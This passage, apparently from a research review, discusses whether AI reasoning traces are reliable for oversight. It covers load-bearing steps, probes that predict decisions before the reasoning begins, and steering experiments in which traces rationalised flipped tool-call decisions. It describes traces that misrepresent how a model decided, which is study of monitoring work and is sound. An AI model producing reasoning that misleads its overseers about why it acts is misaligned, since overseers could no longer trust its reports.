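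A step that doesn't affect the answer tells us little about the rest of the trace. The model may have written the same result elsewhere, or the step may have only checked an earlier calculation that the model did use, and found no mistake. In the traces Scalena and colleagues studied, the model needed text that came before the boundary but could do without text that came after it. An overseer who dismissed a whole trace because its ending didn't affect the answer would discard the part that did.

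*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* recommends using traces for monitoring only where the answer depends on them. This sensibly warns against trusting traces on easy questions, but it may be too strict. Lanham and colleagues note that an explanation written after the model has reached an answer can still be accurate. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, expressions of doubt were informative even on questions that the model could often answer early. But an overseer can't rely on such text being accurate, because the model can reach the answer without it.

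This matters most for decisions that need little calculation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could often predict the decision before the reasoning began. Changing the hidden states along the probe's direction flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often contained reasons for the new decision rather than objections to it. As with Cox and colleagues' experiment, it is unclear whether the change affected the decision directly or through the text.

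Models do not always make such decisions before the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that has to decide whether to intervene. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 that a classifier reached from the input text alone. Without this baseline, the modest early score might have been mistaken for evidence that the model had already decided. The decision became clearly readable only near the end of the trace.
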